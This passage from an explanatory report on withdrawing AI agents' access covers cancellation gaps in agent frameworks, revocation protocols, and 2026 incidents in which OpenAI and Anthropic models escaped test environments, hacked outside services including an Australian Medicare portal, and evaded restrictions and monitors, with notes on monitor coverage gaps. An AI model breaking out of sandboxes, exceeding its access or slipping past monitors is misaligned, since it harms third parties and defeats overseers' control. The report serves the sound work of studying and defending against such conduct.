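A claim that a product complies with the profile also doesn't guarantee that it responds to revoked sessions. The draft covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet a company's security rules, but a product needs to support only one of these, so a service that responds only to messages about devices could comply.

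CAEP also has messages that can support partial restrictions. One reports a change in the rights attached to a token, such as a new role. Another reports that the risk level of a user or device has changed between low, medium and high, and a service could respond to a medium risk by limiting an agent to reading. But the profile's list of credential types includes passwords and certificates, not API keys or OAuth tokens. Companies can add types by agreement, and they would have to do so in advance to report a revoked API key.

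These methods would not have helped much in August 2025, because they save minutes after somebody decides to revoke access, and the attackers had 12 days before anybody did. On 20 August Salesloft also thought the problem was limited to Salesforce connections, so it would have had no reason to send Google a signal about the e-mail tokens.

### When the employee who connected the agent leaves

Suppose a sales manager connects a chat agent to her company's customer database and later resigns. The IT department disables her account in the company's login system. But the agent may still be able to get new access tokens without her login, using a refresh token that the database service issued after she gave her consent.

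The database service may have no record that she has left. WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* describes the same problem in ordinary apps, which accept a session until it expires even if the IT department has disabled the user's account. A standard that can end these sessions has been final since 2022, but WorkOS says hardly anyone has implemented it.

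Some services may cancel the manager's grants if an administrator also deactivates her account at the service. Deactivating her account has no effect, however, if the agent connects through the software's own account. Salesloft's connection to Salesforce, for example, used such an account, called an "integration user", as well as individual employees' accounts. An API key may also have no link to the account of the person who created it.

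A company therefore has to deal with agents' connections separately when an employee leaves. Someone has to list the grants she made and the keys she created, revoke those that nobody needs, and ask a current employee to authorise the rest. Even if the service cancels her grants automatically, skipping this step may mean that an agent the whole team relies on stops working the day she leaves. Giving the agent its own identity, with a named employee responsible for it, avoids both problems.

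### Each company controls part of the access

Nobody could have cut off all of Drift's access alone.

| Who | What they could withdraw | What remained outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Drift's OAuth connections, and Drift itself | API keys issued by other services |
| Salesforce | Drift's access to Salesforce, Slack and Pardot | Drift's access to Google e-mail |
| Google | Drift's access to Workspace | Drift's access to Salesforce |
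| A customer | its own connections and API keys | its suppliers' connections |

A Drift customer's data could be at risk even if it had never connected Drift to Salesforce, because one of its suppliers might have. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection to Salesforce. It still replaced its secrets and revoked all trust relationships related to Drift. It couldn't revoke its suppliers' tokens, so it contacted those that handled its data and used Drift themselves to ask whether the attack had affected them. Its advisory of 3 September listed three suppliers. Two had confirmed that they weren't affected, and Sophos was waiting to hear from the third.

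Customers also had to deal with the credentials inside the stolen records. If an employee had pasted a key to the company's Amazon account into a support case, the attackers could keep using that key after Salesforce had revoked every Drift token. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to search their Salesforce records for keys and passwords and replace any they found. Only the customers could do this, because Salesforce had no control over their accounts elsewhere.

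Secureworks, which Sophos lists separately in the same advisory, had less to do because it had shut down its Drift installation and all connected integrations in April 2025, four months before the attackers began exporting data.

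## Stopping work an agent has already handed on

Replacing the stolen tokens, as Salesloft did, prevents new requests, but it doesn't cancel work an agent has already handed to another system. Suppose the office agent schedules an e-mail to all customers for Monday morning, reserves a hotel conference room and passes the guest list to a caterer's agent. On Friday the manager shuts down the office agent and revokes its credential. The mail service may still send the e-mail on Monday, because it checked the agent's permission when it accepted the job and doesn't check again.

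In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how work can continue after the agent that started it has stopped, and propose a protocol for solving this problem. Such work can include queued jobs, scheduled tasks, credentials passed to other agents, and reservations that a later step turns into purchases. Zhou and Zhang add retries, because a system that has no confirmation of whether an operation succeeded may repeat it after the user has withdrawn approval.

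### What each stop signal proves

An operator who shuts down an agent usually receives some confirmation. Zhu and Wang compare what the common signals establish.

| Signal | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A task system acknowledges a cancellation | the system accepted the request or tried to cancel the task | the underlying job, or a job passed on from it, takes effect |
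| The agent's process exits | that one process has ended | other systems run jobs and timers the agent left with them |
| The issuer revokes a token | the issuer no longer treats that token as valid | credentials derived from the token still work, and services finish jobs they have accepted |

All three signals could be genuine in the office example, and the customers would still get the e-mail.

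Two widely used standards treat cancellation as a request: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents give each other tasks. Zhu and Wang think this is the right design, since a remote system may already have passed the point where it can stop. How much a cancellation achieves depends on how far the task has got. A system can often discard a task it hasn't yet accepted. An accepted task may already be in a durable queue, and a running task may have given credentials to helpers. A nearly finished task may take effect before the cancellation arrives.

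### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Cancellation can fail even before work leaves the agent's own machine. In a study cited by Zhu and Wang, Khan tested six agent frameworks with short programs that contained no language model and logged when each action took effect. One test cancelled a run while a tool was busy, and another let a time limit expire.

| Framework | After a cancellation | After a time limit expires |
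|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | action still takes effect | action still takes effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | action still takes effect | no late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | action still takes effect | action still takes effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | action still takes effect | no late action; the software refuses to put a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | action still takes effect | the caller waits past the limit, and the action takes effect before the error appears |
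| LangGraph.js | action still takes effect | action still takes effect |

The cancellation results for the five Python frameworks are for tools running on a separate thread, which works alongside the rest of the program. In three of those frameworks, a tool written as interruptible code stopped properly. Khan gives no result for the other two. An operator who clicks "cancel" can't easily tell which kind of tool is running.

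Pausing for approval has a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can ask a human to approve an action before it runs, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of work awaiting approval. An action on a parallel branch went ahead while the human was deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it.

Khan then ran four language models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to cause this problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. These figures mostly measure how often a model proposes several actions at once, because Khan's program put the approval request and the consequential action on separate branches. On retail and airline tasks from an independent benchmark, the two models tested usually made changes one at a time. The problem is therefore probably rarer in ordinary use, but the frameworks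 do not prevent it.

Khan also found 13 public reports of failed stop controls, two of them about cancellation. None of the 13 described an action going ahead during an approval pause, although an operator might not notice if this happened.

When a paused agent resumes, both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action the agent took earlier in that step can happen twice. Three other frameworks avoid this by recording completed work. An operator would do well to check how the framework resumes work before restarting a paused agent, especially one that makes payments.

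Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before a tool performs it. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate refuses whatever that run submits, even if a leftover thread keeps computing. When Khan routed the actions in the 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause.

This protection covers only tools that submit their actions to SoundGate. A tool that a developer forgets to connect can act freely unless the operating system blocks its other ways of reaching outside systems. SoundGate also can't recall an action it has already released. If it has released the customer e-mail to the mail service's scheduler, cancelling the agent's run on Friday won't stop Monday's delivery.

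### A worker with two sources of authority

Other people may rely on the same systems as the agent, so stopping everything connected to it isn't a good answer either. In Zhu and Wang's main example, two parties, A and B, each authorise the same remote worker. An agent acting under A's authority puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. A then withdraws its authority. A's controller receives a cancellation acknowledgement, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited.

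But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still read it and, for example, turn the reservation into a purchase that A has tried to stop. A could prevent this by shutting down the worker and everything below it, but that would also destroy B's work. If A leaves the worker running without further checks, B's valid authorisation may hide that one of the worker's jobs depends on A's. Zhu and Wang call this laundering A's authority through the shared worker.

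Part of the solution is to determine which agents still have authority after a withdrawal. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegation as a network whose links run from each party to the agents it authorises. If *G* is the network and *e* is the link that somebody withdraws, the agents that should lose authority are

lost(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point through an unbroken chain of delegations, and the backslash means "except those in". An agent loses authority only if every chain leading to it included the withdrawn link.

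Suppose A and B both delegate to worker C, and C delegates to helper D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D should keep their authority because they still have a chain through B. Software that revokes everything below A's link to C would wrongly disable both. If A is C's only source of authority, both C and D should lose theirs when A withdraws. But if D belongs to another company, software that tracks only its own company's agents would leave D's authority in place.

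When people withdraw several links at once, software has to calculate the combined effect. If only A and B authorise C and both withdraw, software that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other chain still valid each time and leaves C running without authorisation. In tests on random networks, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches. An operator could easily make this mistake during an incident, when people withdraw many permissions together.

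In tests on LangGraph workflows, VERA preserved the shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where another chain remained, while revoking everything below the link preserved it in none. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the software works. It is less clear how often agents have several sources of authority. Of 47 workflow diagrams that Liu and colleagues extracted from public LangGraph applications, 31 had a component with more than one parent. But the diagrams show the order in which components run, which may not match who delegated authority to whom.

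VERA treats any one valid chain as enough. If company policy required both A and B to approve, A's withdrawal alone should stop C, so the calculation would need a different rule. Liu and colleagues also leave open how notice of a revocation reaches every system. VERA's calculation can correctly show that B still authorises C, but it does not remove A's message from the queue.

### Retiring, blocking and accounting

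Zhu and Wang therefore track the authority behind each job as well as each worker. Their protocol records every combination of authorisations that would be sufficient for a job, and which one the job actually uses. Suppose either A's or B's authorisation would be enough and the job uses A's. After A withdraws, the job can continue only by switching to B's in a single transaction. The transaction checks that B's authorisation is current and sufficient, and it can't change the remaining work or widen its effects. If the job needs both authorisations, it has no valid alternative to switch to.

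In the example, B's own jobs never used A's authorisation, so they continue. The job in A's queued message has to stop unless B's own authorisation covers it.

The protocol has four main steps:

1. Retire the old authority. A ledger marks A's authorisation as retired and saves a list of the systems involved and the messages already sent under it. From then on, nobody can use the authorisation to issue, delegate or expand permissions.
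2. Block it at every system that could carry out an effect. Each system installs a fence, a check that refuses any later attempt relying on the retired authorisation.
3. Account for messages in transit. For every message on the saved list, there must be evidence that the receiving system accepted it, refused it or let it expire. If the system accepted the message, it must also account for the resulting job.
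4. Report the result. Each system signs a statement of its evidence, and a verifier combines the statements into one verdict.

Blocking has to be a separate step because the systems can't all install their fences at the moment of retirement. Suppose A withdraws at 10:00 and a payment service installs its fence at 10:03. At 10:02 the service may still accept a payment from an existing job. That payment stands, but the service has to issue a receipt proving that it accepted the payment before the fence and that the job can't lead to another payment. If the request had arrived at 10:04 instead, the service would have refused it. The service determines the order from its own log, so nobody has to compare clocks at different companies.

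The protocol has a separate step for messages because one can still be in transit when two services accurately report that they have no open jobs. For example, a travel service may send a message to a payment service and then report no open jobs, and the payment service may report the same just before the message arrives. The protocol identifies each message individually instead of comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave a total unchanged.

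The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | complete proof that the retired authority can cause no new effect at the listed systems |
| Not quiescent | a specific open job, unaccounted message or action accepted after a fence |
| Indeterminate | missing, outdated or conflicting evidence, with no specific problem identified |

If the verifier has evidence of a specific problem, it returns "not quiescent" even when other evidence is missing. Waiting doesn't improve a verdict, so if a mail service hasn't replied after a week, the result is still indeterminate.

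"Quiescent" describes only A's authority. B's jobs may still be running, and any purchase a provider accepted before its fence remains in force. Cancelling that purchase would be a new task that needs its own authorisation.

### The formal condition

Let *c* be the retirement of A's authorisation, *p* any system on the list, and *f*ₚ the fence at that system. Write *x* < *y* when *x* comes before *y*. The retired authority is quiescent when all of these conditions hold:

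- *c* < *f*ₚ for every *p*, so each system installs its fence after learning of the retirement.
- *k* < *f*ₚ for every action *k* that *p* accepted under A's authorisation and that was still open at *c* or came later. Each such action has a receipt, and *p* accepts none after *f*ₚ.
- Every job that relied on A's authorisation has ended, can have no further effect, or has switched to authority that excludes it.
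- *S* = *T* = *R*, where *T* is the saved list of messages, *S* is the set that senders report, and *R* is the set for which there is exactly one final outcome.

The fences are permanent, so the second condition also rules out future actions. A's old authorisation can't become usable again. If A later wants the worker back, A has to issue a new authorisation.

### Tests with an action already scheduled

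Zhu and Wang tested which steps were necessary by having a worker schedule an action before anyone intervened. The worker then acknowledged a cancellation and submitted the action anyway. In two more runs, they checked whether the fence survived a restart and whether it stopped a process that had loaded the ledger before the retirement.

| Controls in place | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
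| Cancellation and retirement | 1 | accepted |
| Cancellation, retirement and fence | 2 | refused in both |
| Retirement and fence, followed by a restart | 1 | refused |
| Retirement and fence, with a process using old data | 1 | refused |

Retirement alone failed because the scheduled action didn't need any new permission. Only the fence at the receiving system stopped it.

These seven runs were part of a set of 17 cases, which also included a job that switched from A's authority to B's, a message still in transit and a system with no fence. All 17 matched the outcomes Zhu and Wang had registered, and a separately written checker agreed with each result. The checker also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to hide the changes.

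A single run is enough to show that an action can remain possible after cancellation. The 17 matches are much weaker evidence that the full protocol would work in a company, because they show only that the program did what its designers expected. The tests contacted no outside provider, and the "actions" were entries in a local record. Khan's tests of SoundGate used real agent frameworks and live models, but no jobs spread across several providers. Nobody has yet shown in practice that a mail service, a payment service and a queue would all supply the evidence Zhu and Wang need.

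### What the protocol assumes

The guarantee across several providers comes from a proof, and it depends on conditions that the operator has to establish:

- The list includes every system and message route that the retired authority could reach.
- Every effect passes through a system that can install a fence.
- Each job has an accurate record of the authorisations it could use and the one it does use.
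- Every message has a unique identity and one final outcome.
- The ledger, fences and receipts survive crashes, and nobody can forge them.

The agent doesn't have to cooperate. Zhu and Wang assume that it may ignore a cancellation, create helpers just before a shutdown or try to reuse old credentials. But the operator has to trust the systems that install the fences and the software that collects their evidence.

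A complete list is probably the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can run ordinary commands may contact a service that isn't on the list, and the verifier could then return "quiescent" while a job was still waiting there. Keeping accurate records may also be difficult, since most IT respondents in Delinea's survey couldn't always tell who had authorised an agent's access.

A provider's own evidence can also be incomplete. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined six routes by which authorised work takes effect and found problems that included missing controls and hidden active work. In Kafka, which many companies use to pass messages between programs, a correct proof might not cover the moment when Kafka adds a message to its log. To close this route without interrupting unrelated work, it was enough to block new uses of the revoked authority and wait for earlier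 work to clear.

### Why a system that reveals nothing can't be certified

Some providers may offer no list of open jobs, no fence and no enforced expiry. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can reliably certify that such a system has stopped.

The proof, applied to the caterer's agent, compares a situation where the agent has no work left from the office agent with one where it has a delayed order that will go out next week. The manager observes the same thing in both, so any verifier that relies on her observations must give the same answer in both, or the same probability of each answer if it uses chance. A verifier that can answer "quiescent" may therefore be wrong about the delayed order, while one that never does can't certify the caterer even when no work is left. The verifier should therefore answer "indeterminate".

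The protocol can't then change that answer to a safe one by waiting. A caterer that never reveals anything, or a provider that never comes back online, can permanently prevent certification. The manager can still contain the problem, for example by asking the caterer to refuse the order, but she has no proof that the caterer will do so.

A company can control work more easily before handing it over. It could hold the customer e-mail in its own queue and pass it to the mail service on Monday morning. If the manager revokes the agent's permission on Friday, the queue can block the e-mail.

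## OpenAI's withdrawal and return of access for its own models in 2026

A company that deploys another developer's agent can change what the agent has access to, but it usually can't change the model. OpenAI can change both for the models its own staff use. In 2026 it withdrew these models' access several times, and it has described much of what it did before restoring it.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How access returned |
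|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | staff use of a model built for long tasks | limited use, after repairs and a test |
| July | work in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | a narrower way to run code, then one workload at a time |
| Announced 18 August | reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | after two weeks, with stronger security and wider monitoring |
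| 20 September | training, evaluation and internal use with tools, for the most capable models | 1 October, with no internet access in training |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model can use real tools in these attempts, so it may cause damage long before anyone outside the company uses it.

### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI designed one internal model to work alone for very long periods, and announced around May 2026 that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff, during which the model sometimes acted outside its restrictions in ways that existing tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI then paused access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted or whether sessions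 already running stopped immediately.

OpenAI made four changes before restoring limited access. They worked as conditions for restoration, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose them in advance or during the repairs.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents. A useful test has to resemble real work in length as well as subject, since an agent that keeps to its limits for ten minutes may not do so for several days. OpenAI says improving results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no figures.

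OpenAI also trained the model further to retain instructions in long sessions, where its models had been worse at remembering them. That makes a typed instruction such as "stop pushing code" more dependable, but the model is still not guaranteed to follow it.

The third change was a monitor that evaluates the whole session, whereas Claude Code's auto mode checks actions one at a time. Suppose the office agent could read salary records, edit a team document and share team documents with a contractor. Each step might pass a check on its own, but together they could give the contractor everyone's salary. A monitor that follows all the steps could stop the agent before it shares the document. OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

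To make that decision, the user has to know what the model has been doing, so OpenAI made it easier to inspect long sessions, view the model's actions and see when the monitor intervened.

However, the user may not be the best judge, because she is waiting for the result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with its training environments. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI doesn't mention requiring a second person to agree before a user resumes a paused session.

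### Replaying the incidents

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they still missed to be low in severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught. The number matters because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If *n* independent replays include no serious miss, the highest rate *p* of serious misses that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, satisfies

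(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

*p* is almost 10% for 30 replays and about 1% for 300. A reader who doesn't know *n* can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that every replay tests the monitor, which may not be true. The model's behaviour is partly random, and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the original situations perfectly, so the model may not have repeated what it did before. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught it behaving badly.

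OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to the model's known failures. Replaying those failures is a sensible way to check the safeguards, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, expects the problem to grow because, if a model surprises its developer by finding several ways past its restrictions, a smarter one should find many more.

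OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One miss that it rated low included unsuccessful attempts, made without good reason, to reach machines that other employees were using. A reviewer who gave more weight to the attempt than to the outcome might have rated it higher.

By 20 July limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This evidence from real work is useful, but it covers only detected violations. OpenAI had also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions, so staff were probably no longer using exactly the version it had tested.

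### Restrictions after the Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. The incident led US banks to tighten the limits on their own agents. OpenAI later attributed the activity to a research model it hadn't intended to release. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use and the most advanced training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools.

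According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This particular pause didn't apply to models that could only produce text.

OpenAI fairly quickly opened a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed each workload, such as a training run or a set of tests, to determine whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Separating running code from internet access makes sense because a lot of research requires a model to run programs, but much less requires it to contact outside services.

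The agents didn't get back all the access they'd had before. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for model-written code and has added network controls meant to ensure that one compromised workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds whether or not it currently needs them. These changes brought the agents closer to least privilege. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had not yet been restored, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

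In August OpenAI also restricted a model, Astra, because of its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A record of good behavior wouldn't have prevented this restriction, because the concern was how much damage Astra could do if it misbehaved even once.

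OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI used smaller runs to collect evidence about how the model behaved, much as an operator does when granting permissions in steps.

The new monitoring includes a rule for cases of doubt:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions.
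2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces a concern.
3. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system notifies the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The agent therefore loses access unless the staff can clear it, which is a safer default than waiting for proof of harm. But if each stage takes the full 30 minutes, the agent can keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. Revoking access that late could still limit an attack lasting several days, but it can't prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. To prevent that kind of harm, OpenAI still has to rely on isolation and on controls that block an action before it runs.

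OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### The pause in September

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

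Before resuming, OpenAI blocked internet access during training, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. It also had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded in some cases, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

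This test was more demanding than replaying old incidents because the agents were looking for new weaknesses, but OpenAI's conclusion is narrow. According to The Tribune, the company found no route to the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, so the safety of the restored access depends partly on somebody responding to alarms.

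OpenAI published this explanation in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also restricted its models that summer, after some of them had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. On 31 August it announced that it had paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic resumed its own tests after strengthening the isolation of high-risk environments and adding a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside tests resumed under new practices, such as verifying before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until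 they had a manual review or a better classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the training pause as similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller. In the spring, Anthropic had similarly frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once they had been fixed.

### The Australian Medicare portal

These pauses could stop OpenAI's agents from doing further harm, but they couldn't help an outside organisation that didn't know an agent had already entered its systems. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI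 found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and the Australian government described the impact as low.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, give the following sequence.

| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
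| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the e-mail |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The notice came 84 days after the access, counting from the US date. During that time, Services Australia had no particular reason to take the portal offline, repair it or search its logs. OpenAI could pause its own agents but couldn't repair the portal, and any other agent or person who found the same weakness could have used it.

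Services Australia caused part of the later delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message. But the agency took the portal offline within six days of receiving the message, while OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 days before sending it. During those 29 days, OpenAI published its 18 August post about safeguards and pauses, which doesn't mention the portal.

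OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He called its response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An incomplete warning in August would probably have been enough, since the agency needed only a few days in September to confirm the weakness for itself. It would still have been reasonable for OpenAI to spend a few days checking first, because a false report wastes the recipient's time.

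Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would investigate why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI found the incident by searching records of past training and evaluation runs. The full search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Owners can learn from such a search what they need to repair, but it happens too late to stop the agent.

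### Learning from limited use

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use, pause when problems appear, and turn those problems into better tests. The long-running model supports this argument because existing tests had missed behaviour that appeared in use. Anthropic also had no warning from its pre-release audits of misbehaviour as severe as that in its summer incidents, and it has since added tests that target it. If a developer waited for tests that could find every problem, it might never use the model.

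But this argument works only if limiting use also limits harm. OpenAI restricted who could use the long-running model, which doesn't by itself limit what the model can reach. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal, and the people affected had no part in OpenAI's experiment. The case for learning from use is much stronger when the agent works offline or in an environment whose owner has agreed to the risk.

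OpenAI itself chose the conditions for restoring access, judged whether it had met them and wrote the public account. It loses time and money while its models are idle, so it has a reason to accept weaker evidence than an outsider would. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which discusses a different OpenAI report, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research recommends outside checks on whether companies have enough evidence for their claims about risk.

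OpenAI let one researcher each from Redwood and METR, another non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The monitor couldn't have alerted OpenAI to misconduct in the rest. Coverage may have improved since, because OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the review.

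OpenAI received a 61-page report from this review, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information. Some redaction is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses could help an attacker. It is less clear why the number of replays in the July test, or the share of unwanted actions caught, would need to be secret.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", with exceptions such as the designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Contact with outsiders is disputed at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its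 rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and worry that OpenAI will use their firing as an excuse to close a channel for independent oversight.

A developer should still be able to pause a model without waiting for outside approval. Microsoft's rule for sponsors, who can disable an agent but must ask somebody else to re-enable it, would suit this situation well. OpenAI could pause its models on its own authority, but a reviewer it doesn't employ would examine the test results, including every miss, before the models regained access.

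## A rule that cuts an agent's authority quickly and restores it slowly

At OpenAI, people decided when to restore a model's access. Software could make this decision instead, by scoring an agent at regular intervals and converting each score into an authorization level, which sets how much the agent may do without asking. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), and tests it in a simulation. Under TRAP, an agent can lose several levels after one bad score, but it regains them one at a time, each after three good scores in a row.

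### From a score to a level

The score *g* combines estimates of trust (*T*), stability (*S*) and risk (*R*), each between 0 and 1:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*.

Shihab and colleagues take these estimates as given and study the rule that uses them. For the office agent, an operator might base trust on the share of recent edits that passed review, stability on how consistently it behaves, and risk on how sensitive its current files are. If the agent moves from sensitive files to harmless ones and its risk estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.20, its score rises by 0.10, even though its work hasn't improved.

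| Level | Matching scores | Score needed to rise into the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.20 | – |
| 1 | from 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | from 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3 | from 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | from 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | from 0.80 | 0.85 |

At each reading, the software applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. **Fall.** If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous reading, the agent moves at once to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already lower.
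2. **Rise.** If the score is high enough for the next level, the reading counts towards a rise. After three such readings in a row, the agent moves up one level and the count starts again.
3. **Hold.** In all other cases the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

With these weights the highest possible score is 0.80, so no agent can climb to level 5. An agent could start there, though, because its first reading sets its starting level directly. For the same reason, an agent that has just fallen to level 1 could get its old level back if a restart erased its history. Claude Code's count of blocked actions has a similar gap because it resets with each session. An operator using TRAP would need to store each agent's level somewhere that survives a restart.

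### The same decline at two speeds

Suppose the operator lets the office agent edit shared documents at level 3 but only read the calendar at level 1. The agent's trust, stability and risk are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.20, so its score is 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which matches level 3. Then it begins to overwrite figures in a confidential budget. The estimates change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and the score falls to 0.24. The drop of 0.295 is well above 0.10, so the agent moves straight to level 1 and can no longer edit anything.

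Someone fixes the fault and the score returns to 0.535. After three readings the agent rises to level 2 but no higher, because level 3 now requires three readings of at least 0.55. The extra 0.05 keeps an agent from switching back and forth between two levels when its score is close to the boundary between them.

Suppose the score falls from 0.535 to 0.24 in five steps of 0.059. The table also shows the symmetric rule, which Shihab and colleagues use for comparison. This rule lowers an agent by one level after three consecutive readings more than 0.05 below the lower edge of its current level.

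| Reading | Score | Matching level | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.535 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.358 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
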